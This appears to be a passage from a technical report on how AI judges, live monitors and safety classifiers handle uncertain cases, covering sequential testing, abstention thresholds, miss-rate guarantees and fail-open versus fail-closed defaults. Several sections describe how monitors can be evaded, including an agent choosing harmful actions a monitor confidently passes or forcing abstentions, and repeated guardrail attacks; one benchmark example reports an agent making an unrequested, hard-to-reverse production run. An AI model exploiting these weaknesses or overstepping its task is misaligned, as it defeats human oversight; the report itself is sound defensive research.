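A third verdict computed from a bad score will be bad too, so the natural remedy is to recalibrate the score. But recalibrating can take a lot of data when one kind of error is worse than the other. To be 95% confident that violations make up less than 0.2% of the cases it passes, the company in the example would have to check about 1,500 of those cases and find no violations.

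The best choice depends only on which side of each probability threshold a case falls, so Charoenphakdee and colleagues propose training a tool to decide that directly, without estimating the probability itself. The tool returns pass, fail or abstain. Its third verdict is not redundant, because there is no calibrated probability to report instead. The developer does have to set the penalties for errors and abstentions before training.

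### Wald's sequential test

Chow's rule sets a fixed penalty for abstaining. In the sequential test that the statistician Abraham Wald devised during the Second World War, the third option is to collect another observation. Coleman's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* traces the test to the US Navy's need to compare two projectile designs. The standard method was to fix the number of paired firings, say 1,000, and declare a design superior if it won more than 53% of them. If each design won between 47% and 53%, neither was declared superior. A Navy captain objected that an experienced officer might see which design was better after a few hundred rounds and stop. The economist Milton Friedman and his colleague Allen Wallis could not solve the problem, so they took it to Wald.

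Wald's test compares two hypotheses by their likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observations are under one than under the other. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an agent breaks a rule in 1% of runs, which is acceptable, or in 10%, which isn't. A violation is ten times as probable under the 10% hypothesis, so each one multiplies the ratio by 10. Each clean run multiplies it by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. To keep both error rates near 5%, the evaluator fails the agent if the ratio reaches 19, passes it if the ratio falls to 1/19, and otherwise runs it again.

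An agent with no violations passes after 31 runs. An agent that commits violations in both of its first two runs has a ratio of 100 and fails. After one violation and 19 clean runs, the ratio is about 1.6, so the evidence barely favours either hypothesis and testing continues. The test can be slow when the true rate lies between the two hypotheses, such as 4%, but it will eventually return one of the two verdicts.

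A tester can also decide whether to continue by comparing, after each observation, the expected cost of stopping with the cost of another observation plus the expected cost after it. Sampling continues while the tester's probability for one hypothesis lies between two cutoffs. In Coleman's example, doubling the cost of an observation narrows this range from 0.35–0.57 to 0.41–0.54, just as a higher cost of review narrows the range for a monitor.

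*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies sequential testing to agents whose behaviour varies from run to run, using the verdicts "pass", "fail" and "inconclusive". A test with a fixed number of runs needs about 100 per scenario to detect a 10-point drop in performance. With 50 scenarios at $5 to $15 per run, each check of an updated agent would cost $25,000 to $75,000. In Bhardwaj's experiments, sequential testing reduced the number of runs by 78%.

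If the money runs out while the ratio is still between the boundaries, "continue" becomes "could not determine" and the company has to apply its default. Recording a pass just because the agent had not failed yet would be a mistake.

Some sequential methods can't give a pass at all. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a monitor that calculates, after each step of an agent's work, how many times more probable the scores so far are in a failed run than in a successful one. It raises a flag if this ratio exceeds 1/α, where α is the false-alarm rate the developer will accept. With α at 5%, the threshold is 20. If the score distributions are known exactly, a successful run has at most a 5% chance of ever being flagged, however long it lasts and however often the monitor checks. The guarantee is weaker when the developer has to estimate the ratio from data. In either case, the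 absence of a flag shows only that the evidence of failure hasn't reached the threshold.

Concluding that there is no difference is also distinct from not having found one yet. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) considers a developer who labels a model's answers one at a time to learn whether an update improved the model's accuracy, reduced it or left it unchanged within a set tolerance. Concluding "unchanged" also requires evidence, so the developer keeps labelling until the evidence supports one of the three conclusions.

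Sequential testing works only if each observation adds information. Running a judge a hundred times on the same cut-off log adds no evidence about the missing line. An evaluator who treated the hundred answers as independent observations could cross one of Wald's boundaries and report a confident verdict on a case that was still undetermined.

### Reporting the probability instead

A sceptic could accept all this and still propose that the tool report a probability instead of a verdict. Whoever acts on it would choose among their options by weighing the possible consequences for them. Elkan similarly recommends training a classifier on the data as given, then computing decisions from its estimated probabilities. If the consequences change, nobody has to retrain the tool.

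This is enough when past outcomes make the probability trustworthy, the users know their costs, and the possible next steps are the same for every uncertain case. Content moderation can come close to meeting these conditions. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, a second model estimates the probability that the moderating model is right, and the system sends the case to human review if the estimate is below a threshold based on costs. If every uncertain case goes to the same reviewers, adding an "undetermined" label would not change how any of them is handled.

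When the next step depends on the cause, the tool must also report the cause. The sceptic might call the result a probability with a note attached, and a supporter of the third verdict might call it an undetermined verdict with its cause. The company would take the same next step either way, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about what to call the result.

The proposal is weaker where nobody can check the risk estimate. An evaluator judging a new model has no large record of how often similar models caused harm. A reported risk of 3% would be an expert's opinion, and a reader could easily mistake it for a measured frequency.

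Somebody also has to choose the threshold for acting on a probability, since a command either runs or doesn't. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that language models choose very different thresholds. They told each model how accurate its prediction was likely to be and recorded the accuracy at which it escalated half the time. For GPT-5-mini this was 53%, which is right only if an error is about twice as bad as an escalation. For GPT-5-nano it was 91%, which is right only if an error is about eleven times as bad. Two other models were so cautious that the fitted figure was above 100%.

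Some models made better decisions when told the relative costs of an error and an escalation. If an error costs four times as much as an escalation, a model should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 75%. GPT-5-mini made the choice with the lower expected cost in 65% of cases before the researchers gave it this ratio and in 76% afterwards, or 87% when it also reasoned for longer. Qwen3.5-9B hardly improved until it had both the ratio and time to reason. The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-9B to write out the expected cost before deciding, and it chose correctly in almost every case, including on a type of task absent from its training. But it still needed to be given a reliable probability. When the researchers removed the stated accuracy from the prompt, the model made up a figure and its score fell to about 84%.

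## Calibrating when to abstain

Language models abstain at very different thresholds by default, so developers who want a tool to abstain at the right times usually set its threshold themselves. To do so, they need a sample of cases whose correct verdicts they know.

### Coverage and selective risk

For a tool that can abstain, coverage is the share of cases on which it gives a pass or a fail, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. A stricter threshold for deciding a case usually lowers both.

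In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested JEV, a commercial judge that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no explanation. They treated the highest probability as JEV's confidence. The table shows JEV's results on 4,850 questions. Each question asked either which of two answers was better or whether the supplied evidence supported an answer.

| Confidence needed for a verdict | Coverage | Selective risk |
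|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | about 11% |
| At least 0.9 | 77% | 5.3% |
| 1.0 | 48% | 2.2% |

A tool can avoid all errors by always abstaining, or reach full coverage by never abstaining. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) therefore requires both a minimum coverage and a maximum selective risk, and *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) pairs its limit on risk with a guarantee about how often the tool acts.

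A tool keeps more coverage at a given risk when its correct verdicts tend to have higher confidence than its wrong ones. A common measure of this is the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a ranking no better than chance.

A score can be well calibrated and still rank verdicts badly. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) had judges state their confidence as a number while comparing chatbot answers. For Llama-3.1-70B on one dataset, the stated confidence differed from the actual accuracy by 7 percentage points on average, compared with 11 for the researchers' own confidence measure. But the stated confidence had a ranking score of 0.47, slightly worse than chance, while their measure scored 0.74. A threshold on the stated confidence would have discarded about the same proportion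 of correct verdicts as wrong ones.

### From a threshold to a guarantee

A threshold that worked on past cases may have worked by luck. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, a paper for the 2025 machine learning conference ICLR, use a method that allows for this:

1. Collect a sample of cases like those the tool will face, and have people label each with the correct verdict.
2. Run the tool on the sample and record its verdicts and confidence.
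3. Starting with the strictest threshold, count the verdicts that the tool would give and the errors among them. From these, calculate an upper bound on the true error rate.
4. Lower the threshold until the bound exceeds the target, and keep the last threshold that met it.

The table applies this to an invented sample of 400 labelled cases, with a target of at most 10% errors. The upper bound is the true error rate at which a sample would have this few errors only 5% of the time.

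| Threshold | Cases decided | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 120 | 4 | 3.3% | 7.5% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 11 | 5.5% | 8.9% |
| 0.85 | 260 | 20 | 7.7% | 11.0% |

The developer should choose 0.90, which gives 50% coverage. At 0.85, the observed error rate is still below 10%, but the sample is too small to rule out a true rate above 10%.

A developer who tries every threshold and picks the most permissive one that passes will sometimes pick one that passed by chance. Starting with the strictest threshold and stopping at the first failure keeps the overall chance of this mistake at 5%. The developer can instead divide the 5% among all the thresholds tested, but this makes each test harder to pass.

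SCOPE has a more lenient rule. For a 10% target, each correct verdict adds 0.1 points, each error subtracts 0.9, and a threshold is acceptable if the total is at least 1. In the example, 0.85 now qualifies, because 240 correct verdicts add 24 points and 20 errors subtract 18. This rule gives higher coverage but a weaker guarantee. The error rate is at most 10% on average over all the samples a developer might have drawn, so a developer with an unlucky sample can end up above 10%. Jung and colleagues' method limits the chance of that happening, here to 5%.

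### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction takes a different approach, in which the tool returns the set of all labels that it cannot rule out. Suppose a monitor measures how far a transcript is from typical harmless transcripts and from typical violations. A developer collects labelled examples of both. If a new transcript is further from the typical harmless ones than about 95% of the labelled harmless transcripts are, the monitor rules out "harmless". It tests "violation" in the same way, and there are three possible results:

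- **One label remains.** The monitor reports a pass or a fail.
- **Both labels remain.** The transcript would be normal for either class, so the monitor cannot tell them apart.
- **No label remains.** The transcript is unlike both classes, so it is probably outside the monitor's scope.

The last two are both undetermined verdicts but have different causes, so a prediction set can show part of the cause as well as the verdict.

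An empty prediction set indicates a novel case only if the score measures how typical a case is. Many tools use class probabilities instead. If a tool keeps only labels with a probability of at least 0.8, a familiar but ambiguous case with two labels at 0.5 each gets an empty set. A novel case may get a single label, because classifiers can be confident about unfamiliar material.

The guarantee is that the set will contain the true label at least 95% of the time across all cases, so more than 5% of the single-label verdicts can still be wrong. Suppose 600 of 1,000 cases get both labels and 400 get one, and 50 of those 400 are wrong. The set contains the true label in 95% of all cases, but the selective risk is 12.5%. A developer who wants to limit selective risk has to bound it directly, as in the previous method.

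### How the methods perform

Researchers have tested these methods mostly on judges of answer quality and factual accuracy, where labels are plentiful. The results are therefore better evidence of whether the statistics work than of how well safety monitors would perform.

Jung and colleagues had judges choose the better of two summaries, and counted a verdict as correct if it matched the majority of human annotators. The target was 90% agreement, with at most a 10% chance of falling short. In 1,000 random splits of the data, each with 500 cases for calibration, the method met the target 91% of the time, with 56% coverage. Two simpler methods did much worse. Accepting GPT-4's verdict whenever its confidence was at least 90% met the target in 42% of splits. Choosing the confidence threshold from GPT-4's observed error rate, without an upper bound, met it in 47.5%, with almost the same coverage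 as the full method.

The full method also had a better confidence score. The researchers gave the judge examples of ratings by five annotators, had it predict how each would rate the new pair, and averaged the predictions. Confidence is low when the simulated annotators disagree. For GPT-4, this score at least halved the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

In a test on chatbot answers, human annotators agreed with each other less on the pairs where the judges abstained (82%) than on the pairs the judges decided (90%). Some of those abstentions probably came from an ambiguous criterion, which a stronger judge could not resolve.

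SCOPE addresses another source of false confidence: judges often favour whichever answer comes first. The judge compares each pair in both orders, and the method averages the probabilities. A judge that always prefers the first answer thus ends up near 50% and abstains. On MT-Bench, four judges were wrong in 22–27% of cases without abstention. With a 10% error target, SCOPE brought the average error rate of all four just below 10%, but coverage was only 25% for the smallest judge and 54% for the largest. With a 5% target, coverage fell to 2% and 7%. The researchers also removed all pairs that people rated as ties, so coverage on unfiltered data could be lower.

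Low coverage is less of a problem if abstention leads to a useful next step. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), judges first checked factual answers from memory. If a judge's confidence was too low, the system searched the web and the judge tried again with the results. It abstained only if its confidence then fell below a second threshold. With a target of at most 20% errors, the search raised one judge's coverage on a set of real search-engine questions from 7% to 82%. In 14–29% of cases, however, searching made the judge less certain.

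The judge in that system cannot itself report an undetermined verdict, because its prompt allows only "True" or "False" and tells it to use its "best judgment" if the search results are inconclusive. Abstention comes entirely from the threshold on the judge's probabilities. The formal guarantee applies only to a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the system searches many pairs for the one with the highest coverage. The average error rate still stayed below the target in every test, and the researchers describe a stricter version that corrects for searching over many pairs.

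Li and colleagues measured success differently, by how much accuracy a system loses when a cheap judge decides the easy cases. JEV's verdict stood if its confidence was at least 0.9, and otherwise OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra decided. On 1,610 pairs of answers not used to set the threshold, JEV decided 68.5%. The combined system was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. The researchers then tested two new sets of difficult questions, using 100 labelled pairs to set a threshold for each. The system sent 74% of the pairs to GPT-6, as a good threshold should when the first judge is weak. It matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2% but saved only a quarter of the cost.

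In this design, the second judge's answer is final even if that judge is unsure. On JudgeBench, a set of hard reasoning and coding questions, JEV made 75 errors, and GPT-6 made the same error in 15 of those cases. Escalation cannot correct errors that both judges make, so a company that needs fewer such errors must let the second judge abstain too.

### Where confidence fails to predict error

A threshold only helps if the tool is less confident when it is wrong. Li and colleagues found two kinds of material on which this tendency was weaker or absent. One was pairs in which the worse answer was written more elaborately. When JEV's confidence was between 0.90 and 0.95, it was wrong on 17% of these pairs, compared with 5% of pairs in which both answers had the same style. Raising the threshold to 0.99 solved the problem and the system matched GPT-6, but it had to escalate 76% of the pairs.

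The other was long prose that the judge had to check for false claims without a reference text. JEV was right 53.5% of the time, but its average confidence was 0.91. Its ranking score was 0.498, so no threshold could separate its correct verdicts from its errors. Two GPT models did about as badly and were even more confident. For this kind of material, the developer should have the tool abstain on everything or give it a source to check against.

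Missing evidence can have the same effect, as with Laya, whose confidence did not fall when the decisive passage was cut off. A calibration sample would reveal the resulting errors if the people labelling it had seen the full documents. If they see only the tool's input, they have to guess the label or leave the case out. Leaving such cases out removes the ones on which the tool should learn to abstain, and the guarantee then applies only to cases that people could settle.

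Labels can also be wrong. A reviewer re-examined 26 answers that both JEV and GPT-6 had apparently misjudged and found that the evidence did not support the benchmark's label in 24 of them. Every guarantee of this kind limits disagreement with the labels, so it is less reliable when the labels are wrong.

### Rare violations

Suppose a company's agents produce 10,000 transcripts, 10 of which contain violations. A judge that passes everything makes 10 errors, an error rate of 0.1%. It meets a 1% target without ever abstaining, but it misses every violation. The calibration method described above would certify this judge, because the method only limits the overall error rate.

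Developers should therefore limit errors within each class, with one maximum for the share of violations that the tool passes and another for the share of harmless cases that it fails. The judge in the example passes every violation, so it would exceed the first maximum.

A tool's miss rate depends on how abstentions are counted. If a tool flags four of ten violations, passes one and abstains on five, it has missed 10% of all violations but 20% of those it decided. The 10% is the relevant figure if a competent reviewer settles the other five. If the company lets undetermined cases through by default, six of the ten violations get through.

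*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) directly limits the miss rate of judges that block or allow messages. It calculates the upper bound on that rate from labelled attacks alone, so adding harmless examples does not tighten the bound. The same formula gives the number of labelled violations needed to be 95% confident that the miss rate is below a given limit.

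| Limit on the miss rate | Violations needed if the tool misses none | If it misses one | Random transcripts containing the first number, at 1 violation in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | about 29,000 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | about 59,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | about 299,000 |

Even if Anthropic's live monitor had caught all 52 dangerous actions in its test, the result would have shown only that its miss rate was below about 6%.

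These numbers are minimums, because a real tool will usually miss more than one violation in a large sample. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate that if the true error rate is 5%, a developer needs 179 labelled cases for an 80% chance of meeting a 10% limit. The same calculation applies to the rate of missed violations, but only labelled violations count as cases.

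An average error rate can also hide a group with a high error rate, such as a particular kind of tool call, so a company may want a separate guarantee for each group. With fifty groups, Priye and colleagues find that each needs 450 cases if the true error rate is 5%, and 13,407 if it is 9%. Certifying a tool that only just meets its limit therefore takes far more cases, and the developer may do better to improve the tool or accept a looser limit.

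Comparing many versions of a tool on the same labels also raises the number of labels needed. With a single prompt that misses nothing, a developer needs 22 labelled attacks to show with 90% confidence that its miss rate is below 10%. If the developer tests 20 prompts and divides the allowed chance of error among them, as one of Jawad and colleagues' methods does, showing this for any one prompt takes 51 attacks with no misses. In 4 of 12 settings, that method could not certify any of its 20 prompts, and it returned none instead of the best uncertified one. This is a "could not determine" verdict about the tool itself, since an uncertified prompt may still be safe.

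When the methods did certify a prompt, its miss rate on new data was always within the limit. Stricter limits could block more harmless messages, though. With one judge and dataset, 58% of harmless messages got through at a 10% limit on missed attacks, compared with 86% at a 20% limit.

Few companies can read 299,000 transcripts to find 299 violations. Most will have to stage violations or collect known ones, and the guarantee then covers only violations like those. This matters because miss rates can vary with the test material, as they did for Anthropic's live monitor. Using only violations that the monitor flagged would be worse, because the sample would contain none that it missed.

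### Shifts and adversaries

All these guarantees assume that future cases come from the same distribution as the calibration sample. Suppose a judge is wrong on 2% of the easy cases it decides and 30% of the hard ones. With the same judge and threshold, the selective risk is 4.8% if 10% of the decided cases are hard, but 16% if half are.

Jawad and colleagues list changes in the mix of attacks, the users or the judge model as possible causes of such a shift. An update to the model being checked can also cause one. Limiting errors within each class protects against a change in the base rate alone, because the miss rate does not depend on how common violations are, but it does not protect against new kinds of violation.

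Some shifts are harmless. Jung and colleagues calibrated their judges on answers from one group of chatbots and tested them on answers from others, and the judges still met their targets more than 90% of the time. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* repeated its web searches after about three months. More than half of the pages across the two sets of top results appeared in only one set, but the old thresholds still kept the error rate below the target. Apparently the new pages were about as useful as the old ones.

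Li and colleagues chose one of their thresholds using 96 pairs, only 32 of them from JudgeBench. The threshold was for a system that escalated to GPT-5.6 and was meant to lose at most two points of accuracy. On new pairs from the easier dataset, the system scored 0.8 points higher than GPT-5.6 alone, but on new JudgeBench pairs it scored 4.8 points lower.

The small sample was part of the cause. In simulations with GPT-6 as the second judge, thresholds chosen by the observed loss led to losses above the two-point limit 40–50% of the time, however many labels the researchers used. Requiring a pessimistic estimate of the loss to stay within the limit reduced this to about 5% with 96 labels, and setting a separate threshold for each dataset reduced it to 0.6%. A company whose monitor covers both coding agents and customer support should calibrate it separately for each.

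An adversary is a harder problem than an accidental shift because the guarantee limits an average over cases, and an adversary chooses which cases to send. An adversary who finds one kind of attack that the tool confidently passes can use it every time. Repeated attempts also help the adversary. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, there would be an 87% chance that at least one of 40 attempts succeeded.

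Jawad and colleagues simulated attackers who could try many variations of the same attack. A prompt that an ordinary optimiser had written for average performance missed 37% of single attacks, and about 80% of attackers got through within 40 attempts. With a prompt certified at a 10% limit, at most 7% got through within 100 attempts. This is encouraging, but the researchers point out that their guarantee does not cover repeated attempts, and a different attack could have a different result.

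In AI oversight, the adversary may be the agent that the monitor is checking. An agent that can predict the monitor's scores could choose a harmful action that the monitor will pass with high confidence, so the threshold for abstaining would not stop it. If the company lets undetermined cases through by default, the agent's task is easier, because it only has to make the monitor abstain.

### Checks after deployment

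The easiest check is to track the abstention rate, which requires no labels. Suppose a tool abstained on 30% of its calibration cases and now handles 1,000 cases a week. If nothing has changed, the weekly rate should mostly stay between about 27% and 33%. A weekly rate of 40% means that the cases or the tool have changed, and the developer should find out which before trusting the old threshold.

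A steady abstention rate is weaker evidence. JEV's confidence on prose without a reference averaged 0.91, so a large influx of such cases might raise the error rate to nearly half while barely changing the abstention rate. Companies therefore also need to audit cases that the tool decided, by having people label a random sample and recalculating the upper bound. Reviewers' answers on escalated cases cannot replace this audit, because they cover only cases where the tool abstained.

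Random audits find false alarms well but rare misses poorly. If a monitor catches 8 of the 10 violations in 10,000 transcripts, the other 2 are among nearly 10,000 passes. An audit of 500 random passes has only about a 10% chance of including either. Auditors can improve their chances by sampling more heavily from passes with higher suspicion scores or riskier actions, as long as they correct for this when estimating the miss rate. They should still include some passes with very low scores, since violations that the monitor confidently missed would be among them. Staged violations inserted among real transcripts measure the miss rate directly, but only for the kinds of violation the company has thought of.

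A system can also adjust its threshold as feedback arrives. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) describes a method that keeps selective risk below a limit during use, provided that conditions drift only within set bounds. The method needs an automatic verifier to check whether each released output was a failure, and its guarantee does not cover harm that the verifier cannot detect. Such a verifier is often available for mathematical answers, but when an agent deletes a database, feedback may come weeks later as a customer's complaint, or not at all.

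## Uncertain cases in live monitors and safety classifiers

Thresholds and error guarantees apply only when a tool produces a score. A live monitor sometimes produces no score because its request times out or its reply is unreadable. The software must still either run the agent's action or stop it.

### One command through a live monitor

Suppose a user asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to free disk space. The agent writes a command to delete a folder, but the command names the folder only through a variable, such as "OLD_BUILD". According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code first checks the command against fixed rules that the user or an employer can set to allow a command, deny it or require a prompt. If no rule settles the matter, the command goes to auto mode, the live monitor.

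The monitor searches the conversation for where the variable was set. If it finds nothing, it can't determine what the command would delete, so it blocks the command. The block clears once the user names the exact path or the agent resubmits the command with the path written out. The agent can usually look up the path immediately, so the missing evidence only delays the command by a retry.

The monitor blocks some actions because information is missing, but it treats other gaps more leniently. If it lacks information about whether a code repository is public, it does not block an upload for that reason alone and judges the content by its other rules. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* also warns that the monitor may allow a risky action when the user's intent is ambiguous or context is missing.

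The check itself can also break down. The table shows what Anthropic documents for several kinds of failure.

| Failure | What happens | What the agent or user learns |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor's model is overloaded or times out | Claude Code denies the action, and the agent usually retries | Auto mode cannot determine whether the action is safe, often with the cause |
| The monitor's reply is unreadable | Claude Code denies the action, and a retry usually works | The check gave no usable answer |
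| A separate safety filter refuses the monitor's request because of earlier content in the conversation | Claude Code denies the action | This is not a judgement that the action is unsafe, and the agent should move on to other tasks |
| The conversation is too long for the monitor | The user decides, or the action doesn't run if no user is present | The monitor could not review the action |
| The monitor is unavailable when a subagent (a helper agent) hands in its report | Claude Code delivers the report | The main agent should verify the work before acting on it |

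A verdict can also stop applying after it is given. If a user's own script changes a command after the review, Claude Code can deny the command because the verdict was about the earlier version. The agent can then submit the new version.

### Failing open and failing closed

A system fails open if it lets an action through when the check gives no verdict, and fails closed if it blocks the action. Claude Code generally fails closed on commands but fails open, with a warning, on subagents' reports. This split is reasonable because the main agent can still check a report, whereas a command may delete something permanently.

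Which default is cheaper depends largely on the cost of a wrong block. Suppose timeouts happen at random, so an unchecked action is as likely to be a violation as any other, say 1 in 1,000. At the costs used earlier, $1,000 for a miss and $10 for a wrong block, letting the action through has an expected cost of $1 and blocking it has an expected cost of about $10, so the system should fail open. But if the agent retries a few seconds later and a wrong block costs only 10 cents, blocking is cheaper and the system should fail closed.

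Retries help only if the fault is brief. In older versions of Claude Code, an expired login made every check fail, and auto mode denied every action that needed a check until a new login took effect. Claude Code now renews the login and retries the check once. Where the check runs on Anthropic's servers, auto mode also stops after ten responses in a row without a verdict, so the user learns of the outage instead of returning to hours of denials.

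Failures are not always random. Long sessions can exceed the monitor's length limit, and the safety filter blocks requests that contain sensitive material. Violations could be more common in either group than in ordinary traffic. A developer can find out whether they are by later rerunning a sample of the failed checks with a monitor that can handle them, and then choose a default for each kind of failure.

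Other defaults fall between allowing and blocking. *CAGE-1* (2026), a framework for evaluating companies' agents, recommends that when evidence or authority is lacking, a system should fail closed, escalate, quarantine or narrow the action. In the disk-space example, narrowing could mean moving the folder somewhere recoverable instead of deleting it. A miss would then do much less harm, so the company might accept the action without a verdict. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) raises a similar idea as a research question, suggesting that thresholds for intervening could depend on how reversible an action is, how critical the task is and how much risk has built up in the session.

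### How deployed tools label doubt

Qwen3Guard, a family of safety classifiers from Alibaba, labels content "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial". The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes two ways to turn these labels into a binary verdict. Strict mode counts "controversial" as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe.

The choice between strict and loose mode can matter more than the size of the model. On one benchmark, the 4-billion-parameter version had an F1 score of 91.6 in strict mode and 73.8 in loose mode, while the 0.6-billion-parameter version scored 90.2 and 73.9. (F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful cases caught, here on a scale of 0 to 100.) Loose mode did better on some other benchmarks, presumably because their labels treat more borderline content as acceptable.

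The average scores in the report use whichever mode did better on each benchmark. A developer can't do this with live traffic, because knowing which mode is better requires the correct labels. A developer who has to pick one mode should therefore expect lower scores than these averages.

The "controversial" label is useful when the criterion is ambiguous. Developers can use strict mode for a children's app or loose mode for a research tool, and they can see which cases the choice of mode affected. But none of the three labels is reserved for messages that were cut off or lack the context needed to judge them.

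A reply may also contain no label. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic-language models, extracts Qwen3Guard's labels from the generated text by matching a pattern. A malformed reply won't match, so the developer's code has to handle that case. If a program searches for "unsafe" and treats everything else as safe, it fails open on malformed replies, even though nobody decided that it should.

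Another version of Qwen3Guard labels a reply after every token as the model writes it, so each label covers only the text so far. A sentence that begins by explaining which cleaning products produce a toxic gas may end by telling the reader never to mix them. A developer who stops the reply at the first "controversial" label will cut off the warning, but one who waits for the end may already have shown the user something harmful.

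Permission systems for agents often have three settings for a command: allow, ask or deny. "Ask" resembles a "could not determine" verdict, but it is an action. For example, a user who sets a rule to ask before every upload will get prompts even for obviously harmless uploads. What happens to an uncertain command after "ask" also depends on the mode. Claude Code has one mode for automated runs that denies anything that would otherwise produce a prompt, and another that skips nearly all prompts and runs the commands.

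Even when a user is present, an "ask" verdict usually ends in approval. Anthropic found that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably harmless, but 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Users did, however, reject 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. They might review a permission prompt more carefully if it explained what the monitor could not establish, but these figures don't test that.

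*ElephantBroker* (2026), a system for running agents, has a guard with five results: pass, warn, block, require approval and require evidence. "Require evidence" is the closest to a "could not determine" verdict with a stated cause, because the agent must supply proof before the action can proceed. "Require approval" does not necessarily mean the guard is uncertain, since a company can require a person to sign off on all changes to production code even when the earlier checks returned a pass.

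In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), the guard gives the third verdict, "provide corrective feedback", when it has found a fault in a tool call, not when it is unsure. It tells the agent what to fix, such as a missing user ID. If the agent uses up its retries, the guard blocks the call and alerts a person, who receives the full history. A developer could use the same loop for uncertain cases by having the guard request the missing evidence.

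### What a middle score means

Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (July 2026) shows why a developer shouldn't read a middle score on a 1-to-10 scale as doubt. The study had 16 models grade 2,904 coding sessions for severity, from 1 for no issue to 10 for catastrophic and irreversible harm.

The researchers started with real sessions and had a model insert five kinds of failure: exposed credentials, exposed personal data, unwanted deletions, ignored instructions and broader security problems. Each judge received the whole session and a rubric for one kind of failure, but no information about what the researchers had inserted, where, or how severe they meant it to be.

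In this study, "calibration" means closeness to a reference severity score, not agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The reference scores came from a longer process in which several models, given information about the inserted failure, graded the session and corrected one another. The researchers checked 100 of these scores by hand and agreed with 99.

The best single judge, Claude Opus 4.8, ranked the sessions in nearly the same order as the reference, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 means identical order). Without extended reasoning, its scores were off by 1.0 points on average, and Claude Sonnet 5's by 0.96. Judges generally did best on unwanted deletions and worst on ignored instructions.

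Averages like these can hide large disagreements. In one session, a user asked an agent only to fix a bug and write tests, but the agent ran a full production pipeline and made changes that were hard to reverse. In another, the agent saved a website token to a shared file after correctly noting that such tokens are public by design.

| Judge | Unrequested production run (reference 8) | Public token (reference 2) |
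|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

If a company sent a reviewer every session scored 7 or higher, GPT-5.5 would escalate both sessions and the Claude models would escalate neither. A company that replaces its judge therefore has to set the threshold again, even if the old and new judges both rank sessions well.

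Opus 4.8, the judge, gave the production run a 5. It identified a material failure in a production system and lowered the score because the damage was recoverable. It had the whole session, so the 5 didn't reflect missing evidence. To distinguish such a 5 from one given for a suspected catastrophe, the developer would need a second field recording whether the evidence was sufficient.

Disagreement between judges is a better sign of a doubtful case. Apollo Research found that averaging scores from different companies' models improved accuracy. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 together were off by 0.85 points. But two scores of 5 have the same average as a 2 and an 8, and only the second pair is a reason to review the session. The developer would first have to correct for each model's usual severity, since a harsh judge and a mild one will disagree about clear cases too.

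Agreement between judges is weaker evidence than it appears when the judges are related. Errors correlated at up to 0.78 among some Claude models and at 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Running one judge repeatedly helps even less, because averaging its scores doesn't remove its bias. Apollo Research acknowledges a similar limitation in the study. Models produced the reference scores, so the judges could make the same mistakes as the reference and still appear accurate.

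### When no check ran

In all these cases the software receives a reply or an error, but if a check never starts, there may be no sign of a problem.

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 disclosed such a case. According to The Next Web, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the company's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations with the models, produced around 133 million exchanges there. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors couldn't have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker that the safeguards target.

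Because logging was off too, anyone looking for flagged conversations would have found none, just as if all the traffic had been harmless. In February 2026, Anthropic's first Risk Report did not consider these platforms as a source of risk, and the company published a rating of "very low". It has since corrected the rating for that period to "low".

Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 read the human side of all the affected conversations. It flagged 1,197 transcripts: 757 from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from other deliberate attempts to test the models, and 62 from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the 378 tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmful and legitimate uses. This is fairly good evidence that little went wrong, but its strength depends on how much Sonnet 5 missed, and measured miss rates depend heavily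 on the test cases chosen. Anthropic concluded that other, similar gaps were more likely than it had thought.

Counting flags could have revealed the gap much sooner. The later review flagged about 25 transcripts for each week of the affected period. If the original classifiers flagged transcripts at anything like that rate when working, a single week without flags would have been a strong sign that the classifiers weren't running. A more direct safeguard is to record every completed check, including passes, and compare the number of checks with the number of exchanges. Regularly sending a known harmful test message through the system would also work if it takes the same route as real traffic.

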